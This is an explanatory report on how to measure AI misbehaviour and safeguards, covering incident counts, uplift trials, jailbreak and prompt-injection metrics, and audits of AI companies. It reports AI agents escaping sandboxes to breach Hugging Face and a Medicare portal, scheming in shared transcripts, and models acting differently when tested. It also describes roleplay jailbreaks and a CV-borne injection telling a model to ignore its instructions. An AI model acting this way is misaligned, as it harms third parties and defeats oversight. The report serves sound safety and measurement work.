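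OpenAI warns that its reports are not evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The number of published cases is the product of four quantities:

published cases = number of tasks × misbehaviour rate × share detected × share published

Here is an invented example in which a developer's models improve, their use doubles, and its monitor gets better:

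| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | 20 million |
| Misbehaviour rate | 20 per million | 10 per million |
| Actual cases | 200 | 200 |
| Share detected | 10% | 20% |
| Share of detected cases published | 50% | 50% |
| Published cases | 10 | 20 |

Published cases double although the misbehaviour rate has halved. The actual number of cases stays at 200, so people outside the company are no safer overall, even though each task is safer. Outsiders could calculate the year 2 rate as 20 ÷ (20 million × 0.2 × 0.5), or 10 per million, if they knew the number of tasks and both shares, but they usually know none of the three.

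OpenAI's recent changes could produce this pattern. It now monitors all of its evaluation traffic, so it should find more cases even if its models behave better. The cluster of cases in May and June is also hard to interpret. OpenAI began training several new research models in those months, which may have caused a real rise, but the company has also searched that period unusually hard since the break-in.

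Differences in how much companies disclose can be just as misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply describe more incidents in enough detail to include, so the difference doesn't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often. Ranking companies by published incidents would make the most open ones look worse.

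Some researchers collect cases from the public instead. According to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X, and incidents rose 4.9-fold over six months. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but the rate can't be applied to all conversations because people are more likely to post a strange exchange than a dull one. The rise may reflect worse behaviour, more use of agents or more interest in the subject.

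The OECD runs a monitor that labels incidents from news articles. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers several escapes at once and lists the cloud company Modal among those breached. METR found that the agents had entered a computing environment rented by one of Modal's customers but had not compromised Modal's own infrastructure. A count based on such entries could therefore include the wrong victims and miss incidents that no journalist heard about.

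### Twelve weeks to report a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, but it did read non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament:

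| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

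The delay had several causes, and better monitoring would have removed only some of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach by searching records of past agent activity, then at least 29 more days to notify the agency. The company attributes the second gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agency's own systems also missed the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

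Reporting delays make recent months look safer than they were. OpenAI added four June cases to its page in October, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. Suppose 10 incidents occur every month, of which 4 come to light within a month and 8 within three months. At the end of August, analysts would know of 8 incidents from early June but only 4 from early August, and might wrongly conclude that the rate was falling. They can avoid this by allowing the same reporting time for every month, for example by counting only incidents that came to light within 30 days.

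The delay may be longest for the incidents that matter most to outsiders. OpenAI's framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Some delay is justified because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but early totals may leave out the incidents with victims.

### What the law adds

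California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code sets a deadline of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the type of harm.

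These rules require developers to report covered incidents within set deadlines. The deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. They could have shortened the next 29 days, but the report would have gone to officials in California or Brussels rather than to the Australian agency.

The Medicare breach might not have qualified anyway, because most of California's definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. European law also focuses on serious harm, and it is less clear how far it covers models that a developer uses only internally. Neither law makes developers publish how many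 tasks their agents perform, so the reports will still give the number of incidents but not the rate.

### Trials of uplift

Controlled trials solve the denominator problem, because the researchers decide how many people take part. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with access to a model than with other available tools. Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers use a safer task that requires similar skills.

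*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know which participants had used a model.

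Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6, so the trial doesn't rule out uplift.

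Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The model group got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, models made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 or so times as likely, but the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 included no effect. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

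The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable, so the result doesn't show that they are safe.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based work. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

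The two results are compatible because a model can explain a procedure well without giving a beginner the manual skill to carry it out. Participants in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A developer that measured uplift only with written questions might greatly overestimate how many people could complete the physical work. Written tests are still relevant to an attacker who has laboratory skills but lacks knowledge.

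### Adding a group with the safeguarded model

A trial with two groups measures what a model adds. To measure what a safeguard takes away, researchers need a third group that uses the same model with its safeguards on. Suppose 6% of people succeed with the internet alone, 18% with an unsafeguarded model and 9% with the safeguarded one. The safeguard's effectiveness is 1 − (9 ÷ 18) = 50%. However, 6% would have succeeded without any model, so only 12 percentage points were uplift, and the safeguard removed 9 of those:

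share of uplift removed = (18 − 9) ÷ (18 − 6) = 75%

Both figures are correct. The first measures the fall in successful attempts, and the second measures how much of the model's own contribution the safeguard blocked. Calculating the second requires the internet group.

Neither trial had all three groups. Hong and colleagues, who describe theirs as the largest public randomised trial of its kind, used models without safety classifiers. Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards in place, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. This suggests the safeguards stopped few participants, but without an unsafeguarded group nobody can tell how much the safeguards slowed people down or how many answers they made less useful. Comparing the two trials doesn't help, because their tasks, participants and success criteria differed.

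A trial with a third group needs many more participants. In the example, distinguishing the safeguarded model's 9% from the unsafeguarded model's 18% would take about 220 people per group, or 660 in all. Distinguishing the safeguarded model's 9% from the internet's 6% would take about 1,200 per group. It is therefore much easier to show that a safeguard helps than to show how much uplift remains.

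The comparison group also has to reflect what people could really use. Hong and colleagues blocked all language models for the internet group, which was the right design for measuring what models add to the internet. To measure how much a safeguard on one model protects the world, researchers should let every group use freely available open-weight models, so that the result accounts for displacement to those models.

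### The limits of trials

Even a two-group trial is demanding. Each of the 153 participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions, for a maximum of nearly 24,000 hours across the trial, and 25 left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. A three-group trial with hundreds of people could be out of date before it finished.

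Trials also raise ethical problems. They teach participants skills that could be misused, and they give the unsafeguarded group access that the developer would otherwise refuse. Publishing exactly where beginners got stuck could help someone overcome those obstacles. Researchers can choose harmless materials and supervise the laboratory, but each precaution makes the trial less like a real attempt.

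The volunteers differ from attackers too. Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates and did not let them consult other people. A determined group could work together for a year and hire an expert. Participants also know whether they have a model, because there is no placebo for it, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Those without a model may try less hard.

### Near misses

No trial can measure how often a model will contribute to a real catastrophe, and waiting to count real catastrophes is unacceptable. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are more common and can be counted instead. Pilots in the United States have reported near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, so that airlines can fix a hazard before it causes a crash.

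The statistical case for counting near misses is strong if they have the same causes as disasters. Suppose a developer records 40 cases a year in which an agent gets past every protection but the last, and tests show that the last one fails 1% of the time. The developer should expect 0.4 disasters a year, or one every two and a half years. If a new safety measure reduces the near misses to 20, it should also halve the expected disasters. The developer could see the drop in near misses within a year, and it is unlikely to be chance, but would need decades of disaster records to see the same improvement.

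Near misses and catastrophes may have different causes. Most near misses might involve careless agents that delete files, while a catastrophe might require an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing. Training could then halve the near misses without changing the risk of catastrophe. Near-miss counts also depend on detection and disclosure, as incident counts do, and they fall if staff become afraid to report.

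This last problem also affects whole companies. METR's investigators say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text. METR's incident list includes two cases that companies shared anonymously. Anonymity can make reporting less risky for companies, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check which safety measure failed.

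OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". One of METR's investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it might be the last one. The attack did real damage and came close to doing more. To judge how much more, investigators would have to find out whether the agents would have caused more severe harm in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigations to cover this question, but it was outside the scope METR had agreed with OpenAI.

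## Which information-security metrics fail for model behaviour, and why

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from their sandbox through previously unknown software flaws. Engineers can fix such flaws one at a time and test each fix. The agents' readiness to attack another company is harder to fix because no line of code contains it. Developers can make that behaviour rarer with further training, but they have no test that would show it is gone. Several metrics that work for software flaws are therefore meaningless for a model's behaviour. Others still work because they describe the computers, staff and permissions around the model.

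### Closing a software flaw and closing a jailbreak

Security researchers number publicly known software flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE. CVE-2026-56132, for example, is a flaw in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read XML files. Certain inputs made the library write past the end of the memory reserved for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Attackers can sometimes use such an overflow to take over a program.

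A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by finding the line that writes too far and adding a check on the length. To confirm the fix, she gives the old and new versions the same malicious file, which should overflow only the old one. Anthropic similarly credited its models with finding a known bug only if their input produced different results in the patched and unpatched versions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). A correct length check also stops every other file that would have overflowed at that line, including files nobody has written yet, so the programmer can consider the flaw closed.

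A jailbreak report describes one input among countless similar ones. In the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, users ask a model to play a character that can do anything. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), developers have programmed their systems to stop this attack, but roleplay can still work, particularly when combined with other techniques.

Suppose a developer retrains a model after someone reports a jailbreak, then tests more than the reported prompt. The results might look like this:

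| Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The reported prompt, word for word | 90% succeed | 0% succeed |
| 1,000 rewordings of it | 60% succeed | 4% succeed |
| 1,000 jailbreaks based on other ideas | 5% succeed | 7% succeed |
| 1,000 harmless requests on the same subject | 2% refused | 5% refused |

The top row corresponds to the programmer's test. A team that ran only that test would close the report even though one rewording in 25 still works. The bottom two rows show side effects, which can occur because training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other requests. Adding a length check to libexpat can also introduce a bug, but it is unlikely to affect how the library handles unrelated files.

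After researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak behind the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use it, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). This is a quick and substantial improvement, but the figure is a rate that depends on which attempts the company tested. Someone who can try hundreds of rewordings without losing their account may still succeed.

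*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems, cites a proof that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Testing is still useful, because such a prompt may be very hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues say testing can raise the difficulty of an attack beyond what many attackers are able or willing to take on.

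### Five assumptions behind software metrics

Metrics for software flaws generally assume that:

- the same input gives the same result, and similar inputs give predictable results
- someone has written down exactly what the system should do
- the system keeps instructions separate from data
- people can list and count the system's parts
- the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it

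All five usually hold for ordinary programs. One exception was Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. But someone had written the software to do this, and investigators could find the instructions responsible. Evaluation awareness in a model can arise without anyone intending it, and no one can find it by reading the code.

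Randomness is the easiest problem to reduce. A developer can make a model always choose the most likely next word, which makes its responses to an identical prompt much more consistent. The model is still hard to predict, because changing one word of the prompt may turn a refusal into an answer. A tester who has seen the model refuse one prompt has therefore learned less about similar prompts than a programmer learns about other inputs from reading a length check in a program's code.

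### Why prompt injection has no equivalent fix

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has explained what happens when a system can't separate instructions from data, starting its comparison with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a clinic's website finds a patient's record by inserting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name may be able to make the database return every patient's record.

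Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, but David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security staff who treat the two attacks alike will choose the wrong defences. In a prompt injection attack, a job candidate might hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

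Parameterised queries completely fix SQL injection. A website sends the database a command and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text as data, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. When a recruiter asks it to assess a CV, it receives the instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Developers can put tags around outside text or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make a successful attack less likely, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the outside text. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

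This difference affects what a team can usefully count. If 940 of a website's 1,000 database queries are parameterised, the team has 60 left to fix. Once it has fixed them properly, attackers can no longer use SQL injection against those queries. A team that puts tags around outside text in all of its prompts can't conclude that prompt injection will no longer work, so it has to report how often attacks succeed, and in how many attempts. These rates are still useful because they differ enormously between models, as Gray Swan's tests showed.

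A team can also measure what an attacker would gain by succeeding. David C recommends limiting an agent's actions with ordinary software, and quotes the rule that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, of which 12 read emails from strangers and 5 of those 12 can also make payments. Removing payment rights from those five would prevent strangers from using them to steal money, however persuasive the emails were. The number of agents that break the rule is a sound metric because the company can count them exactly, and reducing that number limits the damage even if the model remains easy to fool.

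SQL injection has a complete fix, but websites were slow to adopt it. Attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. David C worries that companies will suffer a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection.

### What becomes possible with an exact rule

Both a model and a small program can receive far more inputs than anyone could test. The program is easier to check mainly because people can state exactly what should never happen.

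Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude and the researchers turned the expectation behind each test into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude then proved such statements for 239 entry points in the libraries, and that the proof checker Rocq verified every step.

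The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing cannot cover them all, but a proof can. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET, and the work took a few weeks.

Nobody can write a comparable statement for "the model never helps anyone make a nerve agent". Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, what else they can find and whether the chemistry is right. A developer could prove that a model never outputs any word on a particular list, but other words could describe the same procedure. OpenAI's Model Spec is a kind of written specification, but people or other models have to interpret it to decide whether a response complies.

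The size of models is another obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that formal methods would have to handle the algebra inside neural networks, scale to today's large models and keep pace with frequent changes, at an acceptable cost. Anthropic's project weakens the cost objection for ordinary software. Cheaper proofs could eventually help with models too, but researchers would still have to decide what to prove about a harmful answer.

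Proofs about software also have limits. Anthropic's proofs apply only to particular starting points and to a mathematical model of one type of computer, and they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. The blog kirancodes.me describes a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, for files up to a gigabyte. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times and found no memory flaws in the proved code, but it found bugs outside the part the proof covered. Metz argues in *Cyber Defence* that specifications have limits too, because designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

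Many rules for ordinary software are also unwritten. In Anthropic's bug tests, Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should have followed. It found 8 when it had only the code and tried to reason through whether the program was correct, and all 21 when the researchers also gave it the rule that each bug broke. That overstates how much a specification would normally help, because the researchers had pointed to the one rule that mattered, while a full specification might also contain thousands of rules that the program obeys.

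### Vulnerability counts

A count of software flaws can be meaningful because each flaw has a location in the code. If ten people report the same missing length check, the maintainers can tell that all ten reports describe one flaw. The number of flaws is also finite, and each correct fix reduces it by one, although nobody knows how many remain.

Counts of discovered flaws need careful reading. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with its models, had found 37,966 by November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity checked the 7,349 listed in Anthropic's public ledger. He counted 5,276 confirmed, unique flaws, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, and maintainers had fixed 217 flaws.

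The largest figure counts "candidates", Anthropic's (2026) term for every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has reviewed it. Anthropic also counts duplicates as real when it calculates the share of reviewed findings that are genuine, which it puts at 94.2%. Applying that rule to the ledger's 5,276 unique flaws and 1,654 duplicates would give (5,276 + 1,654) ÷ 7,349, or about 94.3%. Counting only unique flaws gives about 72%. Both percentages are correct but measure different things, and readers can calculate the second because the ledger lists duplicates separately.

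Testers can't agree as easily on how to categorise jailbreaks. The 231 universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert found for Gemini 3.1 Pro might be 231 separate weaknesses or many versions of a few ideas. A tester could reword each one ten times and report 2,310, even though the model hadn't changed. Blocking one jailbreak also doesn't bring the developer measurably closer to eliminating them all.

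The attack success rate on a fixed set of requests, together with the effort needed to find a new jailbreak, is a better measure than the number of jailbreaks found. Developers could still count jailbreaks for their own planning if they grouped those that the same filter change stops, so that fifty prompts blocked by one change count as one problem.

### Severity scores

Counting flaws treats a trivial one the same as a catastrophic one, so security teams also rate each flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The base score depends on factors such as whether attackers can reach the flaw over the internet, whether they need a password, and how much data or control they would gain. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021 and received a 10. It still has that score because an unpatched copy is as easy to break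 into now as it was then.

This approach doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks, because the harm from an answer depends on what the attacker could have found elsewhere. Anthropic modelled its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale on CVSS but made the score depend on what other tools can already do. In its example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score 0, as SecurityBrief New Zealand also reports. A CJS score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that the scorers compared with the jailbroken model.

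If a jailbreak gives an attacker something new, scorers add up its ratings on the scale's four factors, which include capability gain and discoverability. The total determines a level from 1 to 4. Scorers may raise that level if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

Adding the four ratings assumes that a point for discoverability matters as much as a point for capability, which nobody has shown. Averaging the resulting levels would be worse, because each level is several times more serious than the one below. If each step meant five times the harm, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 at CJS-1. A model with one CJS-4 and three CJS-1 jailbreaks would then have a lower average level (1.75) than a model with four CJS-2 jailbreaks (2), even though its jailbreaks would be more than six times as serious in total.

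The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. If the government had accepted Anthropic's comparison with other public models in June, the jailbreak would have scored 0, so even with an agreed scale, the two sides would have argued about which tools to compare against. That might still be progress, since outsiders can test whether another model finds the same flaws. But a developer shouldn't be the only one to score jailbreaks of its own model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Riegler and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the scale will become a shared standard that no single company controls.

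A moving baseline can also hide a growing danger. If every developer's model became able to help with a certain attack, a jailbreak that unlocked that help in any one model would score 0, even though attackers had become more dangerous overall. Regulators would need a separate record of what all available models can do together.

### Flaw databases

A CVE record names a product and the affected versions, so a company can check whether it runs one of them. Vassilev and colleagues have also assigned identifiers to types of AI attack, such as NISTAML.018 for prompt injection and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training so that a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can use these identifiers to confirm that they are discussing the same kind of attack. Unlike a CVE number, though, NISTAML.018 covers a whole class of attacks, so no developer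 can mark it as fixed.

A more useful record would cover a family of related jailbreaks. It would name the model version and its filters, describe the technique in general terms, and give the success rate of new rewordings on a given date. Publishing the working prompts themselves could do lasting harm. The details of a software flaw become less dangerous as people install the patch, but a jailbreak that a filter blocks 99% of the time remains useful to a patient attacker. Anthropic instead collects possible hacking jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service where outside researchers report security problems. The reports help Anthropic improve its filters, but other developers and their customers can't search them.

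### Time to patch

Even for software, the time to patch depends on knowing when a fix is complete, and programmers can misjudge this. In OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers securely, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that strangers could reach before logging in, even when administrators had excluded that code. In version 10.5, the maintainers moved a check earlier. Claude then found two ways around the check, which the maintainers closed in version 10.6, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). Counting only to the release of version 10.5 would have understated the time to patch, but the maintainers could say exactly which routes remained open.

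The time to patch a jailbreak depends on how low its success rate must fall to count as patched. Suppose 60% of new rewordings succeed when the jailbreak is reported. A filter cuts this to 5% after one day, and an update cuts it to 1% after ten days. The time to patch is one day with a threshold of 5% and ten days with a threshold of 1%. By day 40, attackers have found better wordings and 8% succeed, so the jailbreak no longer counts as patched under either threshold.

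A developer can make time to patch a meaningful metric by setting the threshold in advance, testing wordings that the filter's designers haven't seen, and repeating the test after a month or two. It should also publish the rate of wrongly refused requests, because a company could cut its time to patch by making the filter stricter after every report, which would block more legitimate requests from programmers and security staff. Anthropic can make a filter stricter by widening what it calls the "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. It gave Fable 5 a wider margin than earlier models.

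Being able to update a filter within hours is still an advantage. Software maintainers have to persuade thousands of users to install a patch, while a developer that runs its own model can protect all its customers at once. Developers lose this advantage with open-weight models, because people who have downloaded one don't have to install updates.

### Coverage percentages

To calculate coverage, a team needs a complete list of the items to review, which it can often make for software. In the study that included OpenSSH, Claude listed more than 17,000 settings across 25 open-source projects and identified 3,842 that affected security, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. A team that has reviewed 1,921 of those 3,842 settings has covered half and knows which ones remain.

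Test coverage is a poor metric for language models because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most would be gibberish, but a million test prompts would still be a vanishingly small share of the meaningful ones. Measuring coverage of the model's weights doesn't help either. Programmers can measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, then write tests for the lines they missed. But in many language models, nearly every weight contributes to every response, so one prompt would give almost 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the model responds to another.

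Testers can instead draw up a table of harms and kinds of attack and report the success rate for each combination. A blank cell shows that nobody has tested that combination, such as roleplay attacks on chemistry questions. Even a full table covers only the attacks somebody thought of, so testers should add a random sample of real conversations. Coverage percentages remain useful for the systems around the model, where a developer can list what needs to be covered. For example, a developer can report the share of agents that run in a sandbox or the share of activity that monitors check.

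### Penetration tests

Herley's point that a penetration test can prove a weakness exists, but not that there is none, applies to both software and models. The main difference is that a software company can then fix the weakness and have the testers confirm that their attack no longer works, while an AI developer can confirm only that similar attacks now succeed less often.

A model's test result also depends on the software around it. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small language model, with 1.2 billion weights, to find software flaws. The full system found all nine weaknesses they had planted in a program. Without the hand-written parts, the same model produced no confirmed crashes and pointed to the right line of code for only two of the nine. They also cite work in which one unchanged model's success rate on a set of computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending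 on the software around it. These results measure ability, but the setup can affect safety just as strongly, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face break-in.

Penetration testers should report the model's version, instructions, filters and tools, and repeat the test when any of these changes. They should also be free to adapt their attacks to the defences. Vassilev and colleagues write that new defences often look very powerful at first but soon fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen. They want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. Reporting the time or cost to the first successful attack would be more informative than reporting a pass or fail.

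If an agent might misbehave without any attacker, testers also have to allow for evaluation awareness, which isn't a problem with a server.

### Compliance checklists

The best items on a security checklist describe a condition that an inspector can verify and that evidence links to less harm. One example is "Every remote login requires a second proof of identity." Microsoft's researchers found that this requirement prevents most account takeovers, and an inspector can check it in an afternoon and expect the same result the next day.

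An item such as "the model is robust against manipulation" gives an inspector nothing definite to check. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust against manipulation but doesn't define robustness in testable terms, as Riegler and colleagues point out. The EU has postponed these obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, which leaves time to write a definition. The easy substitute, "the developer has tested the model for jailbreaks", is an output metric, so a company could satisfy it with one afternoon of weak attacks.

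A better requirement would state a result the model must achieve, so that an inspector could find that it had failed. For example, experts with 40 hours and full knowledge of the filters should fail to find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, and the model should refuse fewer than 1% of ordinary biology questions. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, and regulators would have to raise the standard as attackers improved.

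### Is software really so different?

A security engineer could object that this comparison is too favourable to software. In the same 25 open-source projects, Claude found 94 combinations of settings that silently switched off a security control. One, which had existed for 21 years, could make a server accept anyone when it was supposed to require a certificate from every visitor. Attackers also adapt to software defences, and Anthropic argues that looking for individual flaws never guarantees that a program is secure.

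The objection is right about finding flaws, because in both fields people discover them by searching, and a search that finds nothing proves little. The objection is less convincing about fixing flaws. Once somebody noticed the 21-year-old conflict, programmers could identify the two settings responsible and change how they interact. No comparable edit exists for a model's willingness to play a character that can do anything.

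Software engineers can also reduce the danger from flaws they haven't found by limiting what an attacker can reach. The changes in OpenSSH 10.6 cut by about a fifth the code that a stranger could reach before logging in, which made any unknown flaws in that code harder to exploit. A company can do the same for an AI agent by removing tools, files and network connections that the agent doesn't need. The number of sensitive actions open to an agent that reads outside text is therefore a metric that carries over almost unchanged.

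### Metrics that carry over

The weights of a frontier model are files, and protecting them from thieves is ordinary information security. A developer can count the people and programs able to copy the weights, check that every account with that access uses multi-factor login, and time how quickly it withdraws access when someone leaves. The evidence on which controls reduce break-ins also applies, although a developer may face more capable attackers than the companies studied.

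Logging metrics work well for AI agents because a log either contains an agent's action or doesn't. A developer can have an agent perform 1,000 known actions and count how many appear in the records. David C recommends recording a model's full inputs and outputs where necessary, along with its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine a prompt injection before it works, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. The share of such failures that staff investigate within an hour would be a useful metric.

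Response time also works for both information security and model behaviour, because it measures how quickly people and computers act. Staff can rehearse stopping an agent or closing an account and time each step. The result covers only harm that somebody has noticed, so a developer needs to report it with the monitor's recall.

| Metric | Verdict for model behaviour | Reason | Replacement or addition |
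|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability count | Fails | Testers can reword a jailbreak endlessly and have no agreed way to group the versions | Attack success rate on fixed requests, and the cost of finding a new jailbreak |
| Severity score | Needs a redesign | Harm depends on what attackers can already do with other tools | A dated score with a stated baseline, as in the CJS scale |
| Time to patch | Works only with a threshold | A fix lowers the success rate, which can rise again | Time until new rewordings fall below a set success rate, with later rechecks |
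| Coverage percentage | Fails for prompts | Nobody can list all the meaningful prompts | Success rates for each harm and kind of attack, plus samples of real use |
| Penetration test | Partly works | A success proves a weakness, but a failure reveals little beyond one setup and budget | Time or cost to the first success, with attackers who adapt |
| Compliance checklist | Weak | Terms such as "robust" have no testable definition | Required test results, including a limit on mistaken refusals |
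| Agent permissions | Carries over | Ordinary software enforces them | Number of agents that read outside text and can take sensitive actions |
| Access to the weights | Carries over | The weights are files | Staged attempts at theft |
| Log completeness | Carries over | Testers can compare the log with known actions | Share of failed tool calls that staff investigate promptly |
| Response time | Carries over | Staff can rehearse and time each step | The monitor's recall, reported alongside |

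## What audits and outside reviews of AI companies found

A developer can count its agents' permissions or time its own response to an alert, but outsiders usually see only the figures it chooses to publish. To learn more, some outside reviewers read companies' published safety policies, some attack the products that any customer can use, and a few work inside a company with access to its code and records. Reading policies takes the least effort, but it reveals the least about whether a safety measure works.

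### Twelve published safety frameworks

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks describing how they would manage catastrophic risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks published by then. Six other companies that had made the same promise had not published one.

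The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. They scored each framework on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% meant "not mentioned at all" and 100% meant the highest possible standard. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". The researchers then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they thought most important.

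Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The standard was deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't mean that a company is much worse than its competitors. But companies could improve a good deal by borrowing from one another, since a framework with the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

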